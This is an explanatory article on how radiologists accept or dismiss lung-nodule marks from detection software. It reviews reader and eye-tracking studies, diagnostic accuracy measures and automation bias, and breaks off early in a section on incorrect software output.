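# How radiologists combine software marks for lung nodules with their own findings

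## Lung nodules, the software that marks them and the decision left to the radiologist

A lung nodule is a roughly round spot in the lung, up to 3 cm across, visible on a chest radiograph (an ordinary X-ray) or a computed tomography (CT) scan. Most nodules are harmless (old scars or small lymph nodes, for example), but some are early lung cancers that surgery can still cure. Since the early 2000s, manufacturers have sold software that marks possible nodules, and many newer products also score how likely a nodule is to be malignant. The decision stays with a radiologist, the doctor who reads the image and writes the report. The radiologist can accept a mark, dismiss it, or report something the software missed, so the result for the patient depends on both the accuracy of the software and how well the radiologist uses its output. Researchers have studied these decisions for some twenty years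 and found that radiologists reject many correct marks and also follow wrong ones.

### Small spots in a large search area

*The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* (Brims, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025), from the Thoracic Society of Australia and New Zealand, sets the upper size limit for a lung nodule at 30 mm; from 30 mm up, doctors call it a mass. On CT a nodule may be solid, non-solid (a hazy patch through which vessels remain visible) or part-solid. Some nodules need no follow-up. Popcorn-like calcification or visible fat points to a benign nodule, as does the small, smooth, triangular shape of a lymph node against the lung's lining. A solid nodule also counts as benign if it has not changed for two years, and a non-solid or part-solid one if it has not changed for five.

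Nodules turn up by chance in 2.5% to 56.3% of chest CT scans, according to the studies that the guide cites, and 5% to 25% of these incidental nodules prove malignant, depending heavily on the patients. A radiologist who treated every one as a suspected cancer would usually be wrong and would send many healthy people for biopsies. In practice, the important nodules are the actionable ones, meaning those whose size or type calls for follow-up or further tests.

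A radiograph flattens the whole chest into one image, so the ribs, heart and vessels overlap the lung, and a nodule behind them may show only as a faint change in the grey. Fanni, Marcucci and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software with CE Mark for Chest X-ray Interpretation* that the ribs and the mediastinum (the heart and great vessels between the lungs) cover about 40% of the lung tissue.

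CT removes the overlap but makes the search much longer. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* compares the scan to a sliced loaf of bread. As the radiologist scrolls through the slices, a nodule suddenly appears and then vanishes, so it is off the screen for most of the reading time. Williams and Drew (2019) point out in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* that a chest CT may have 1,000 slices and that nodules of 4 to 10 mm make up 0.01% or less of the scanned volume.

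Radiologists don't look closely at all of the lung tissue in a CT scan. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, 13 radiologists read 40 CT scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. If everything within about 3 cm of the gaze counts as searched, they searched 26.7% of the lung tissue on average, in a little over three minutes per scan. The searched region contained between 86 and 143 of the nodules, depending on the reader, and readers reported between 47% and 82% of those. They found between 30% and 73% of all the nodules. Of the 992 correct detections, 990 were close to the reader's gaze, so readers almost always had to look near a nodule to find it, but they still missed many that they had looked near.

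### Three kinds of miss

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who pioneered eye tracking in radiology, used gaze to classify the nodules that radiologists missed on chest radiographs. They counted a search miss if the reader's eyes never rested near the nodule. If the eyes rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition miss, meaning that the nodule never stood out from its background. A longer look counted as a decision miss, because the reader had presumably noticed the spot and judged it to be of no concern. About 30% of the misses were search misses, 25% were recognition misses and 45% were decision misses.

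The mix of misses is different on CT. Williams and Drew cite an experiment with relatively few decision misses, perhaps because a nodule without ribs in front of it is easier to identify once the radiologist looks at it. When reading CT, some radiologists keep their eyes on one region and scroll quickly through the depth of the lung, while others look across each slice and scroll slowly. In the study that Williams and Drew describe, the fast scrollers found more nodules. The fast scrollers' misses were more often recognition misses, while the slow scrollers had more search misses.

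The 600-millisecond boundary between recognition and decision misses is a convention, and some studies use a full second. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* warns that a single cut-off may misclassify misses, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In a large laboratory experiment that Williams and Drew discuss, the data suggested a cut-off at about a quarter of the usual value, but there was little evidence of a clean break at any point. An observer may gather evidence while looking at a spot until there is enough to call it a nodule, in which case recognition and decision misses lie on a continuum.

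To learn more directly what radiologists had noticed, the psychologist Gregory DiGirolamo had them left-click on nodules and right-click on any place where they had considered one, as Radiology Business reported of an earlier presentation of his work. A nodule with neither click was one the reader had not consciously considered. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) then compared six experienced radiologists with six people without medical training. Each viewed 18 chest CTs, nine normal and nine containing 16 nodules in all. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules, but their gaze stayed on the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds on average, against 175 at the same places in normal scans. Their pupils were also larger (1,446 against 1,349 pixels in area), a sign of arousal. The untrained group showed no significant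 difference on either measure.

DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that radiologists' visual systems detect nodules that the radiologists never become aware of. The gaze result is fairly strong for such a small group (p = .005), but the pupil result is weaker (p = .04), and six untrained viewers are too few to establish that the effect comes only with training. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, a 2026 preprint by Alexander, Waite and colleagues, also gives some reason for caution. Its 26 participants, from untrained people to senior radiologists, searched 148 radiographs with one nodule each. They made more microsaccades (tiny, mostly involuntary eye movements) on the nodule than elsewhere when they located it, but not when they chose the wrong place. This suggests that even if some physical signs of detection persist when a nodule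 is missed, others do not.

A mark is the natural remedy for a search miss because it shows the reader where to look. It could plausibly help with a recognition miss too, by bringing the reader's eyes back to the nodule and keeping them there. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small reader study, in which three radiologists read 180 radiographs, once with boxes around suspected lesions and once without. When a box was correct, they looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. The boxes were simulated rather than produced by real software, and the researchers had set them to be right 80% of the time.

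A decision miss is harder to correct. The reader has already looked at the spot and rejected it, and a mark shows only that the software picked it out too. To change their mind, the reader needs a further reason that they believe, such as a high malignancy score. Marks also can't help when the cancer isn't visible on the scan. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) cites a CT screening study in which radiologists missed 15% of the lung cancers. Of the missed cancers, 35% were not visible on the scan, 50% were visible but undetected, and 15% were detected but not diagnosed as cancer. On those figures, marks could help with about half of the missed cancers, and malignancy scores with at most another 15%.

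### From hand-written rules to neural networks

Detection software (CADe, for computer-aided detection) marks places on an image where a lesion may be. Classification software (CADx, for computer-aided diagnosis) scores how likely a lesion is to be malignant. Because detection software does not assess malignancy, its mark is correct if a real lesion lies under it, even a benign one that needs no follow-up.

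The detection systems of the 2000s followed rules that engineers had mostly written by hand. A typical program outlined the lungs, picked out roundish bright spots, measured the size, contrast and shape of each, and discarded those whose measurements fitted blood vessels or crossing ribs. It could use only the features its engineers had chosen to measure, and it left many false marks on normal anatomy.

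Most current systems use neural networks, which learn what a nodule looks like from large numbers of labelled images. The one that Ewals and colleagues tested works in two stages. One network searches the CT scan and lists each suspected nodule's position and radius, and another assigns each nodule a probability of malignancy. The radiologist sees a target on the nodule, coloured orange if the software classes it as malignant, and a confidence level of low, medium or high. Even at high confidence, only 38% of the nodules classed as malignant were malignant. The "benign" label was far more reliable, and was correct more than 99% of the time at high confidence.

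Other products present their results differently. Fanni and colleagues counted 26 programs for chest radiographs with a CE mark, the label that a product needs for sale in Europe. Among those for tuberculosis, one displays a heat map and a score from 0 to 100, while another gives only a positive or negative answer. A yes-or-no answer usually comes from comparing a continuous score with a threshold, above which the software shows a mark. Lowering the threshold finds more lesions but also adds false marks. A radiologist looking at an image without marks cannot tell whether any place scored just below the threshold.

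Software and radiologists also tend to miss different nodules, which is the main argument for using both. *A Systematic Review* of AI for nodules on chest radiographs describes a comparison in which the software missed 68 nodules that radiologists found but caught 91 that they missed. Both missed the nodules in another 89 patients.

Some researchers want the software to account for where the radiologist has looked. DiGirolamo told Popular Science that he plans to train AI models on radiologists' gaze and pupil data, including their responses to abnormalities on scans they called normal. The Radiological Society of North America has described an experimental system called CoRaX, which compares the radiologist's gaze and report with the image and is meant to raise an alert only when the radiologist seems to have missed something. Its developers tested it on simulated errors in existing data,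 so it is still unknown how radiologists would respond to its alerts.

### The measures, with 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest scan and 10 of them have lung cancer. The prevalence, the share of people with the disease, is 1%. In this example, the software flags 9 of the 10 people with cancer and, by mistake, 99 of the 990 without it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
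| Software flags the scan | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Software is silent | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the software flags. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, software that flags 9 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it leaves unflagged, here 891 of 990, which is also 90%. A radiologist looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have cancer. The software flags 9 people with cancer and 99 without, so this value is 9 of 108, or about 8%. If 100 of the 1,000 had cancer, the same software would produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 50%. Software that seems reliable in an experiment with many cancers can therefore produce mostly false flags in a screening programme,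 where cancer is less common.

Odds make the same calculation easier to carry out for a single patient. They compare the number of people with the disease to the number without it, so before the scan the odds of cancer are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of an output is how many times more often that output occurs with the disease than without it. For a flag it is 90% divided by 10%, which is 9. The rule is

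odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio.

A flag therefore raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which is 1:11, or one person in twelve, as in the table. Without a flag, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth, and the odds fall to 1:891.

These figures are based on a single yes or no for each scan. Detection software can put several marks on one scan, so its developers report false marks per image, the average number of marks per radiograph or scan that don't correspond to a lesion. Ewals and colleagues quote published CT systems that find up to 98.1% of nodules with a mean of two false marks per scan. Over 1,000 scans, that comes to 2,000 false marks for a radiologist to look at and dismiss.

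All of these numbers depend on the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every threshold, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags against the share of people without it whom the software flags. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the scores of the two groups overlap completely and 1 if some threshold separates them perfectly. Alexander and colleagues chose the threshold whose point on the curve is nearest to the corner where the software flags every case and nobody without the disease. They note that this method makes no assumption about prevalence or about how serious each kind of error is. That is a drawback in screening, because among the 1,000 people above, a change of one percentage point in specificity affects about ten people, while the same change in sensitivity affects an average of 0.1 people with cancer.

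An ordinary ROC curve ignores location. A reader who mistakes a harmless vessel for a nodule and misses the cancer in the other lung still gets full credit for calling the scan abnormal. A free-response ROC curve accounts for location by plotting the share of lesions marked in the right place against the number of false marks per image. Its horizontal axis has no fixed upper limit because a scan can have any number of false marks.

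### Agreement and override

When a radiologist reviews the software's output, each spot in the lung falls into one of eight cases, depending on whether the software marked it, whether the radiologist agrees with the software or overrides it, and whether a lesion is there. Overriding the software means either dismissing a mark or reporting a nodule that the software left unmarked.

| Software | Radiologist | Lesion present | No lesion |
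|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the spot | Agrees and reports it | Lesion found | False alarm |
| Marks the spot | Overrides and dismisses it | Missed: dismissed correct mark | False mark rightly dismissed |
| Silent | Agrees and reports nothing | Missed: possibly induced by the silence | Correctly left alone |
| Silent | Overrides and reports a lesion | Lesion found by the radiologist alone | Radiologist's own false alarm |

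A false alarm costs the patient worry and perhaps another scan. The two cells marked "missed" can cost a life.

A dismissed correct mark, in the strict sense, is a mark on a lesion that the radiologist missed at first and still rejects after seeing the mark. Fanni and colleagues describe an experiment with radiographs by Schalekamp and colleagues in which the software marked 127 of 239 nodules that radiologists had missed. The radiologists accepted 57 of those marks and dismissed 70. Such dismissals can indicate automation neglect, which means giving the software's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, but a single dismissal may be reasonable. A radiologist who dismissed all 108 flags in the example above would be right 99 times and miss nine cancers.

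A miss induced by silence occurs when a radiologist leaves out a lesion they would have reported alone because the software did not mark it. This is one form of automation bias, in which a person relies on wrong or missing software output when they would have been right alone. The other form is accepting a false mark. Hospital records cannot reveal a miss induced by silence because neither the report nor the software output shows the nodule, and the same is true of a nodule the radiologist would have missed anyway. Only an experiment in which the same radiologists also read without software can tell the two apart.

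Matsumoto and colleagues' study made such a comparison, though with few images. Twelve radiographs contained a nodule but no box. One of the three radiologists found 8 of these nodules without the software display and only 2 with it. The other two did slightly better with it, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. On 12 normal radiographs with a false box, the same reader went from 7 correct readings without the display to 2 with it, while the others went from 12 to 11 and from 12 to 10. All three read with the boxes first, and with only 12 images per group, chance could have had a large effect on the results. Still, the reader who did worst when the display was wrong also reported the most correctly boxed nodules, 95 of 96, compared with 80 and 82 for the other two.

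## Accepting or dismissing a mark: why correct marks are rejected

A mark is useful only if it correctly identifies a lesion that the radiologist missed, because the radiologist would have reported other lesions anyway. In each of three experiments, readers dismissed more than half of the useful marks. The highest proportion was four out of five, in an experiment with older software for chest radiographs.

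### A study of 49 lung cancers

That figure comes from de Hoop, De Boo and colleagues (2010), in *Computer-aided Detection of Lung Cancer on Chest Radiographs*. They used 111 radiographs from people in a CT screening trial of current and former heavy smokers. Forty-six of these people had lung cancer, with 49 tumours in total, and the other 65 had no nodule larger than 5 mm on CT. The researchers included only cancers they could see on the radiograph with the CT scan beside it. The median tumour was about 12 mm across.

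The software drew a circle 5 cm wide around each suspicious place. It marked 30 of the 49 cancers (61%) and averaged 2.4 false marks per radiograph. The six readers were two radiologists and four residents (doctors training in radiology). They first read each radiograph unaided and recorded every suspected cancer, rating their confidence from 1 (very low suspicion) to 4 (definite). Then they saw the circles and could change their answers. Without the software, the radiologists found 63% of the cancers and the residents 49%. The software was about as sensitive as the radiologists but made ten times as many false marks.

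Because the software and the readers missed different cancers, every reader had something to gain. The table gives the counts for each of them.

| Reader | Useful marks | Useful marks rejected | False marks accepted | Own findings withdrawn (on cancers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General radiologist | 5 | 5 | 3 | 23 (3) |
| Chest radiologist | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 (0) |
| Resident C | 13 | 10 | 13 | 35 (2) |
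| Resident D | 5 | 5 | 13 | 35 (2) |
| Resident E | 16 | 14 | 1 | 3 (0) |
| Resident F | 13 | 7 | 15 | 17 (4) |
| All six | 59 | 47 | 54 | 117 (11) |

The readers rejected 47 of the 59 useful marks, or 80%. The radiologists rejected 92% of theirs and the residents 77%. The software still influenced them. They accepted 66 marks, of which 54 were false, and withdrew 117 of their own findings because the software had not marked those places. Together, the six readers found 12 more cancers by accepting marks but withdrew 11 that they had already found.

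Overall performance barely changed. It was measured as the probability that a reader gives a cancer a higher confidence rating than a false finding on a cancer-free radiograph. This probability stayed at 0.72 for the radiologists and rose from 0.58 to 0.61 for the residents, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The software mainly reduced false alarms, since readers withdrew 106 of their own and added 54 new ones.

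Some specialists believe that a radiologist should never drop a finding because the software did not mark it. De Hoop and colleagues recalculated their results as if the readers had followed that rule. Residents would have found 55% of the cancers instead of 49%, but radiologists would have found only 64% instead of 63%. Both groups would have had more false alarms than when reading alone, and the radiologists' overall score would have fallen to 0.70.

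### What a mark is worth

The paper's counts allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, that a mark on a place the reader had already passed over had about a 4% chance of being on a cancer. Each reader had about 10 correct marks on cancers they had missed (59 divided by 6) and about 266 false marks (2.4 on each of 111 radiographs), which gives odds of about 1 to 27. Some of the false marks must have fallen on places the reader had also reported by mistake, but the estimate would still be about 4% even if the software had marked all of the readers' own false alarms.

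Of all the marks, including those on cancers the reader had already found, 10% were correct. Excluding those marks, only 4% were correct, because the reader had already found the easier cancers. The share was even lower for better readers. The general radiologist had 5 useful marks among about 270, or less than 2%, while Resident E had 16, or nearly 6%. The more experienced readers therefore had a sound reason to reject more marks, but this can't explain why they rejected nearly all of the useful ones.

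In the study sample, 41% of the people had cancer. If 1,000 people had a radiograph and only 10 had a visible cancer, and the readers and software performed as they did in the study, there would be 2 useful marks and roughly 2,400 false ones, because one cancer in five had a useful mark for the average reader. About 1 in 1,200 marks on places the reader had already passed over would then be correct.

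A radiologist can look again at a mark, and the second look works like a further test. The readers accepted 20% of the useful marks and about 3% of the false ones, so a useful mark was six times as likely to be accepted, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying odds of 1 to 27 by 6 gives 6 to 27, or a probability of 18%, which matches the 12 cancers among the 66 marks that the readers accepted. About 3% of the roughly 1,600 marks that they dismissed were also cancers.

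### How much of the rejection was reasonable?

A reader who reports only findings that are more likely than not to be cancer would need very strong evidence to accept one of these marks. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 27, so the evidence from a second look would need a likelihood ratio of 27 just to make the odds even, and the reader would have to find that evidence in a spot that had not seemed suspicious a minute earlier.

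But 50% is a high threshold when the next step is only another scan. The right threshold depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a needless scan. If missing a cancer is as bad as 20 needless CT scans, the radiologist should act whenever the probability of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. By that standard, readers were right on average to dismiss the marks they did, since only 3% of those were cancers. Accepting every mark would have been better only if a missed cancer were worse than 33 needless scans, but then most people in the study would have had a CT scan and the marks would hardly have mattered. In the screening example, only about 1 in 200 of the marks that readers accepted would be correct. Readers who seem too reluctant to accept marks in an experiment with many cancers may therefore not be reluctant enough in a screening programme.

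Marks vary around the 3% average, and some of the dismissed ones probably deserved a higher figure. The software marked three cancers that none of the six readers had found alone, and none reported them after seeing the marks. Those three account for 18 of the 47 rejections, and it is hard to blame the readers for them. The other 29 rejections were of cancers that at least one other reader had found without help, so a person could recognise something on the image. Better use of the software might have prevented these 29.

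Telling the readers to accept more marks would probably not have been enough. Their average confidence was 1.9 out of 4 for the correct marks they accepted and 1.8 for the false ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. De Hoop and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and suggested training readers to recognise false marks or showing an estimated probability of cancer with each mark.

### Faint nodules

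De Boo, Uffmann and colleagues (2011) report a second Dutch study, which used a different program, in *Computer-aided Detection of Small Pulmonary Nodules in Chest Radiographs*. Three residents and three radiologists read radiographs from 113 patients, 59 of whom had a total of 101 nodules between 5 and 15 mm. The software marked 47% of the nodules and averaged 1.7 false marks per radiograph. The readers dismissed 94 of 282 correct marks (33%).

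This is much lower than 80%, but the two percentages have different bases. The 282 marks include those on nodules that the readers would have found by themselves. On the same basis, the readers in de Hoop and colleagues' study rejected 47 of 180 correct marks (30 for each of six readers), or 26%, so the two studies' rejection rates are closer than they first appear.

The readers dismissed 68% of the correct marks on faint nodules, compared with 12% of those on nodules that were easy or moderately easy to see. Experience helped only a little with the faint nodules, where the radiologists dismissed 61% of the correct marks and the residents 74%. With the software, the residents' sensitivity rose from 39% to 45%, while the radiologists' went from 50% to 51%. De Boo and colleagues calculated that average sensitivity would have reached 70% if the readers had accepted every correct mark and rejected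 every false one.

De Hoop and colleagues' results fit with this. Of the more visible cancers, which at least three readers had found without the software, the residents found 84% with it, up from 75%, and their overall score rose significantly. The radiologists already found 96% of those cancers, so the software could add almost nothing. Readers thus accept correct marks most readily on the cancers they are most likely to find by themselves.

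### Similar results in mammography

Breast screening has a longer history with such software, and *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) addresses much the same question there. Eight radiologists read 300 mammographic examinations, including 66 with a visible cancer that the original radiologist had missed. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, each reader found on average 3.75 more cancerous lesions with the software but ignored 9.25 correct marks on lesions they had overlooked, a rejection rate of 71%. Sensitivity rose from 55% to 61%, and the number of women each reader would have recalled for more tests rose from 76 to 86.

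Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports about 600 false marks in the study, roughly two per case, and says the readers correctly ignored most of them. With 13 useful marks per reader and 600 false ones, a mark on a place the reader had already passed over was correct about 2% of the time. Such marks were even less likely to be correct for the mammography readers than for the chest readers, and both groups rejected a similar share of the useful ones.

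In the third experiment, Schalekamp and colleagues' study of chest radiographs, the rejection rate was 55%. The three rejection rates can't be compared closely because the lesions, the software and the rules for counting a finding differed.

The link with faintness is not always so clear. In a British trial of breast screening, a single reader working with software recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer and ignored 16 cancers that the software had correctly marked. According to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, two experienced radiologists later compared those cancers on size, subtlety, breast density and the number of marks and found no obvious pattern. With only 16 cases, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of subtlety.

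### Newer software for the lung

Few studies of newer lung software count the correct marks that readers dismiss, and the figures above may not apply to it. Most recent studies report only readers' sensitivity with and without the software. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of CT studies, found that assistance raised sensitivity for nodules, and that false positives per scan increased in four of the five studies that reported them. But a change in sensitivity is the net of detections gained and lost. De Hoop and colleagues' readers gained 12 cancers and lost 11, so such a review would report almost no change and leave out the 47 more cancers on which they dismissed correct marks.

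*An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* reports a test of a neural-network program on 870 emergency department scans that the radiologists there had already read. The program produced 1,862 marks. At least two of three expert chest radiologists agreed that 104 of them, or 5.6%, were on nodules that required follow-up. A larger share of the emergency radiologists' own nodule findings were right (18 of 59), but the software found nearly six times as many actionable nodules. Nobody read the scans with the marks showing, so the study did not measure how many of the 104 a radiologist would have accepted. As with older programs, the few useful marks were mixed with many false ones.

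### A colleague's suspicion and the software's

The most informative recent data come from mammography. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) covers 54,991 women who attended breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists and a modern AI program read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, the case went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

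| Flagged by | Cases flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The software alone and one radiologist alone flagged almost the same number of cases. After discussion, radiologists recalled three times as many of the radiologist's cases as of the software's, but found half as many cancers in them. The gap in the share of recalled women who had cancer is smaller but still large when only invasive cancers are counted. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of the women recalled from the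 software's cases and about 3% of those recalled from the radiologist's. Cases flagged by one radiologist were also recalled more often when a second radiologist agreed than when the software did, although a far smaller share of the women recalled on two radiologists' suspicion had cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists rely less on the software than on each other, which would be automation neglect. This is plausible, but the high yield doesn't prove it. Suppose 86 of the software's cases looked very suspicious on a second look and the other 1,800 looked plainly harmless. A panel with perfect judgement would also have recalled few women and found many cancers among them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledge that cases flagged only by software may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.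 Their follow-up of the women who were not recalled will make it clearer whether the panel dismissed real cancers.

A smaller study of double reading, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, is consistent with this. On their own, the software and the radiologists who read first had almost the same sensitivity (83.6% and 84.3%). After a second radiologist made the final decision, sensitivity was 90.7% when the first reader was a radiologist but only 85.2% when it was the software. The second readers could have dismissed the software's correct flags or trusted it when it flagged nothing, and we can't tell which from the sensitivities alone. The software also gave more false flags than the radiologists did, so the second readers had some reason to discount its flags.

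### Why radiologists dismiss correct marks

Radiologists reject correct marks partly because useful marks are so rare that a radiologist has little chance to learn their value. In the screening example above, there were 2 useful marks per 1,000 radiographs. A radiologist who accepts one in five would accept a useful mark about once in 2,500 radiographs, after dismissing about 6,000 false ones. Nishikawa and colleagues made a similar estimate for mammography, where they thought a radiologist might have to read several thousand screening examinations before finding the software useful.

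The useful marks are also on the hardest lesions, because the reader has already reported the easy ones. Many of these are decision misses, in which the reader saw the lesion but misjudged it, and a circle alone does little to correct that. De Hoop and colleagues describe an experiment with software that both marked suspicious places and gave a likelihood of malignancy. The marks helped readers find only slightly more cancers. Most of the improvement came from the likelihoods, although readers may give such figures too little weight.

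A third possible cause is that readers feel committed to what they have already decided, since accepting a useful mark means admitting that they overlooked or misjudged a cancer. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. De Hoop and colleagues' readers had written down their first reading, yet they withdrew 117 findings, so they were willing to change their minds, at least about low-confidence findings (1.6 out of 4 on average). De Boo and colleagues' readers also looked at each image unaided first, but did not have to write anything down before seeing the marks. If written commitment were a strong influence, they should have dismissed fewer correct marks than de Hoop's readers. They dismissed slightly more (33% against 26%, calculated on the same basis), although the lesions were different and de Boo's readers had to be more confident before a finding counted.

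Radiologists also get lopsided feedback, mostly about the times when trusting the software was a mistake. If a radiologist accepts a false mark on a radiograph, the follow-up CT will usually show the mistake within weeks, but dismissing a correct mark has no visible consequence for months or years. By the time the cancer is found, the patient may be at another hospital, and somebody would have to go back to the old image and its marks to discover that the software had been right. This experience could easily make radiologists more dismissive without making them any better at telling correct marks from false ones.

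### How lung radiologists question a mark

The experiments measure what readers decided but show little about how they decided. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists in a large American teaching hospital for ten months and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Forty radiologists took part, from three departments that used AI to assess lung CT, mammograms and children's bone age. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the software's result.

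On lung CT, the software disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed, usually because it had marked extra places. It gave no reasons for its marks, so the radiologists examined each marked place afresh. They zoomed in and scrolled through the slices above and below, since a blood vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule ends abruptly. They also changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and looked for it on earlier scans. In one case, the software marked three places that a radiologist had not reported. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another radiologist rejected two marks because he saw they were on bone protruding into the chest.

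The breast radiologists, by contrast, glanced at the marked place and moved on, or "blew it off", as one of them put it. Some of their reasons were good, such as when earlier mammograms had already shown a mass. But they also complained that the software marked one group of calcifications and not others that looked identical, and many had concluded that checking its marks was a waste of time.

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the lung radiologists' habit of questioning the software's output, but the two departments also differed in other ways. Each breast radiologist saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, which a mark can help with, and they had fairly explicit criteria for judging the nodules they found. For breast radiologists, the hardest part was deciding whether an abnormality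 was malignant, and a mark gave them no further information about that. CT also offers more ways to test a mark than a mammogram or a chest radiograph does, which may partly explain why de Hoop and colleagues' readers, who were reading chest radiographs, had so little success.

The lung radiologists valued the software highly. When it failed to load one afternoon, one of them phoned the technician and put off her report while she waited. She explained that "every now and then it picks up something real". This attitude suits software whose marks are rarely useful, because radiologists who hold it expect most marks to be false but still consider each one worth checking. The fieldwork shows that lung radiologists can take the marks seriously in a busy department. However, it did not compare their decisions with what later happened to the patients, so it does not show how many correct marks they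 still dismissed or whether they found more cancers.

### Judging one mark

The following proposed procedure combines what the lung radiologists did with what the reader studies found. It is untested, and it assumes that the radiologist has already finished their own reading.

1. Look at the marked place with the mark hidden, then with it showing. A circle can be much wider than the nodule, so search the whole area inside it.
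2. Try to name a harmless structure that explains the spot, such as a vessel, a rib end or a scar. On CT, follow the spot through the neighbouring slices and change the contrast. On a radiograph, check the side view as well. The programs in both Dutch studies analysed only the frontal view, so the side view can add evidence that they didn't have.
3. Find the same place on earlier images. A spot that has stayed the same for years is much less worrying than one that is new or growing.
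4. If a harmless explanation fits, dismiss the mark. If the spot looks like a nodule, report it and judge it as one would any other nodule.
5. If neither is clear, ask how likely cancer is in this patient and what the next step would cost. A small chance may justify a CT scan after an unclear radiograph, particularly for a heavy smoker, whereas the same chance would not justify a biopsy.

"I have already looked there" is not a good reason to dismiss a mark, because a careful radiologist will have already looked at nearly every spot that a useful mark points to. "It marks everything" is not a good reason either, because it is a complaint about the software and doesn't show whether this particular spot is a nodule. A radiologist who regularly gives either reason, or who dismisses marks without enlarging the image, has probably stopped judging each mark individually.

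Accepting marks on obvious nodules but hardly ever on faint ones is also a bad sign, because most of the useful marks will be on the faint ones. The opposite fault is accepting marks without being able to describe a lesion there. Resident D accepted 13 marks on places without a cancer and rejected all five useful ones, which is worse than ignoring the software. Resident E accepted only three marks, and two of them were cancers. How often a radiologist overrides the software is therefore a poor measure of how well they judge its marks, unless somebody also checks which marks were right.

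## Reading when the software is silent or wrong

When a radiologist dismisses a correct mark, the patient is no worse off than if the radiologist had read the scan alone. Automation bias, in which the radiologist accepts wrong output or takes a missing mark to mean there is no nodule, can harm the patient. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from mammography, where researchers have deliberately given readers wrong output and counted the mistakes that followed.

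### How wrong output leads to errors

The absence of a software mark can lead a radiologist to miss a nodule in two ways. In a search miss, the radiologist sees no marks, searches less thoroughly and never looks at the nodule. In a decision miss, the radiologist finds the nodule but is unsure about it, and takes the absence of a mark as evidence that it is harmless. Reading the scan before looking at the output would guard against search misses but not decision misses, because the radiologist can still withdraw a finding afterwards.

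A false mark can cause a false alarm by making a normal shadow seem more suspicious, but many false marks are too obviously wrong to mislead anyone. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of software with radiologists on chest radiographs, describes nipple shadows, catheters and port needles that the software marked as nodules but radiologists easily recognised. The software also marked vessels and bronchi seen end-on. These look round, like nodules, so a mark on one could be more convincing.

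*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured how false software marks affected readers' ratings of brain artery scans. Nine readers rated 20 scans with and without the software. Inexperienced readers rated falsely marked scans "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the software and 7 times out of 30 with it. The number of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

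### Cancers without a mark

The best-known evidence on how readers respond when the software marks nothing comes from *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), although the study was designed to estimate how often readers go wrong when the software does. The researchers chose mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had failed on 20 of the cancers, placing no marks in 9 cases and marking only the wrong places in the other 11. Twenty British screening readers, who had used the same program in an earlier trial, looked at the films and the marks and decided which women to recall for further tests.

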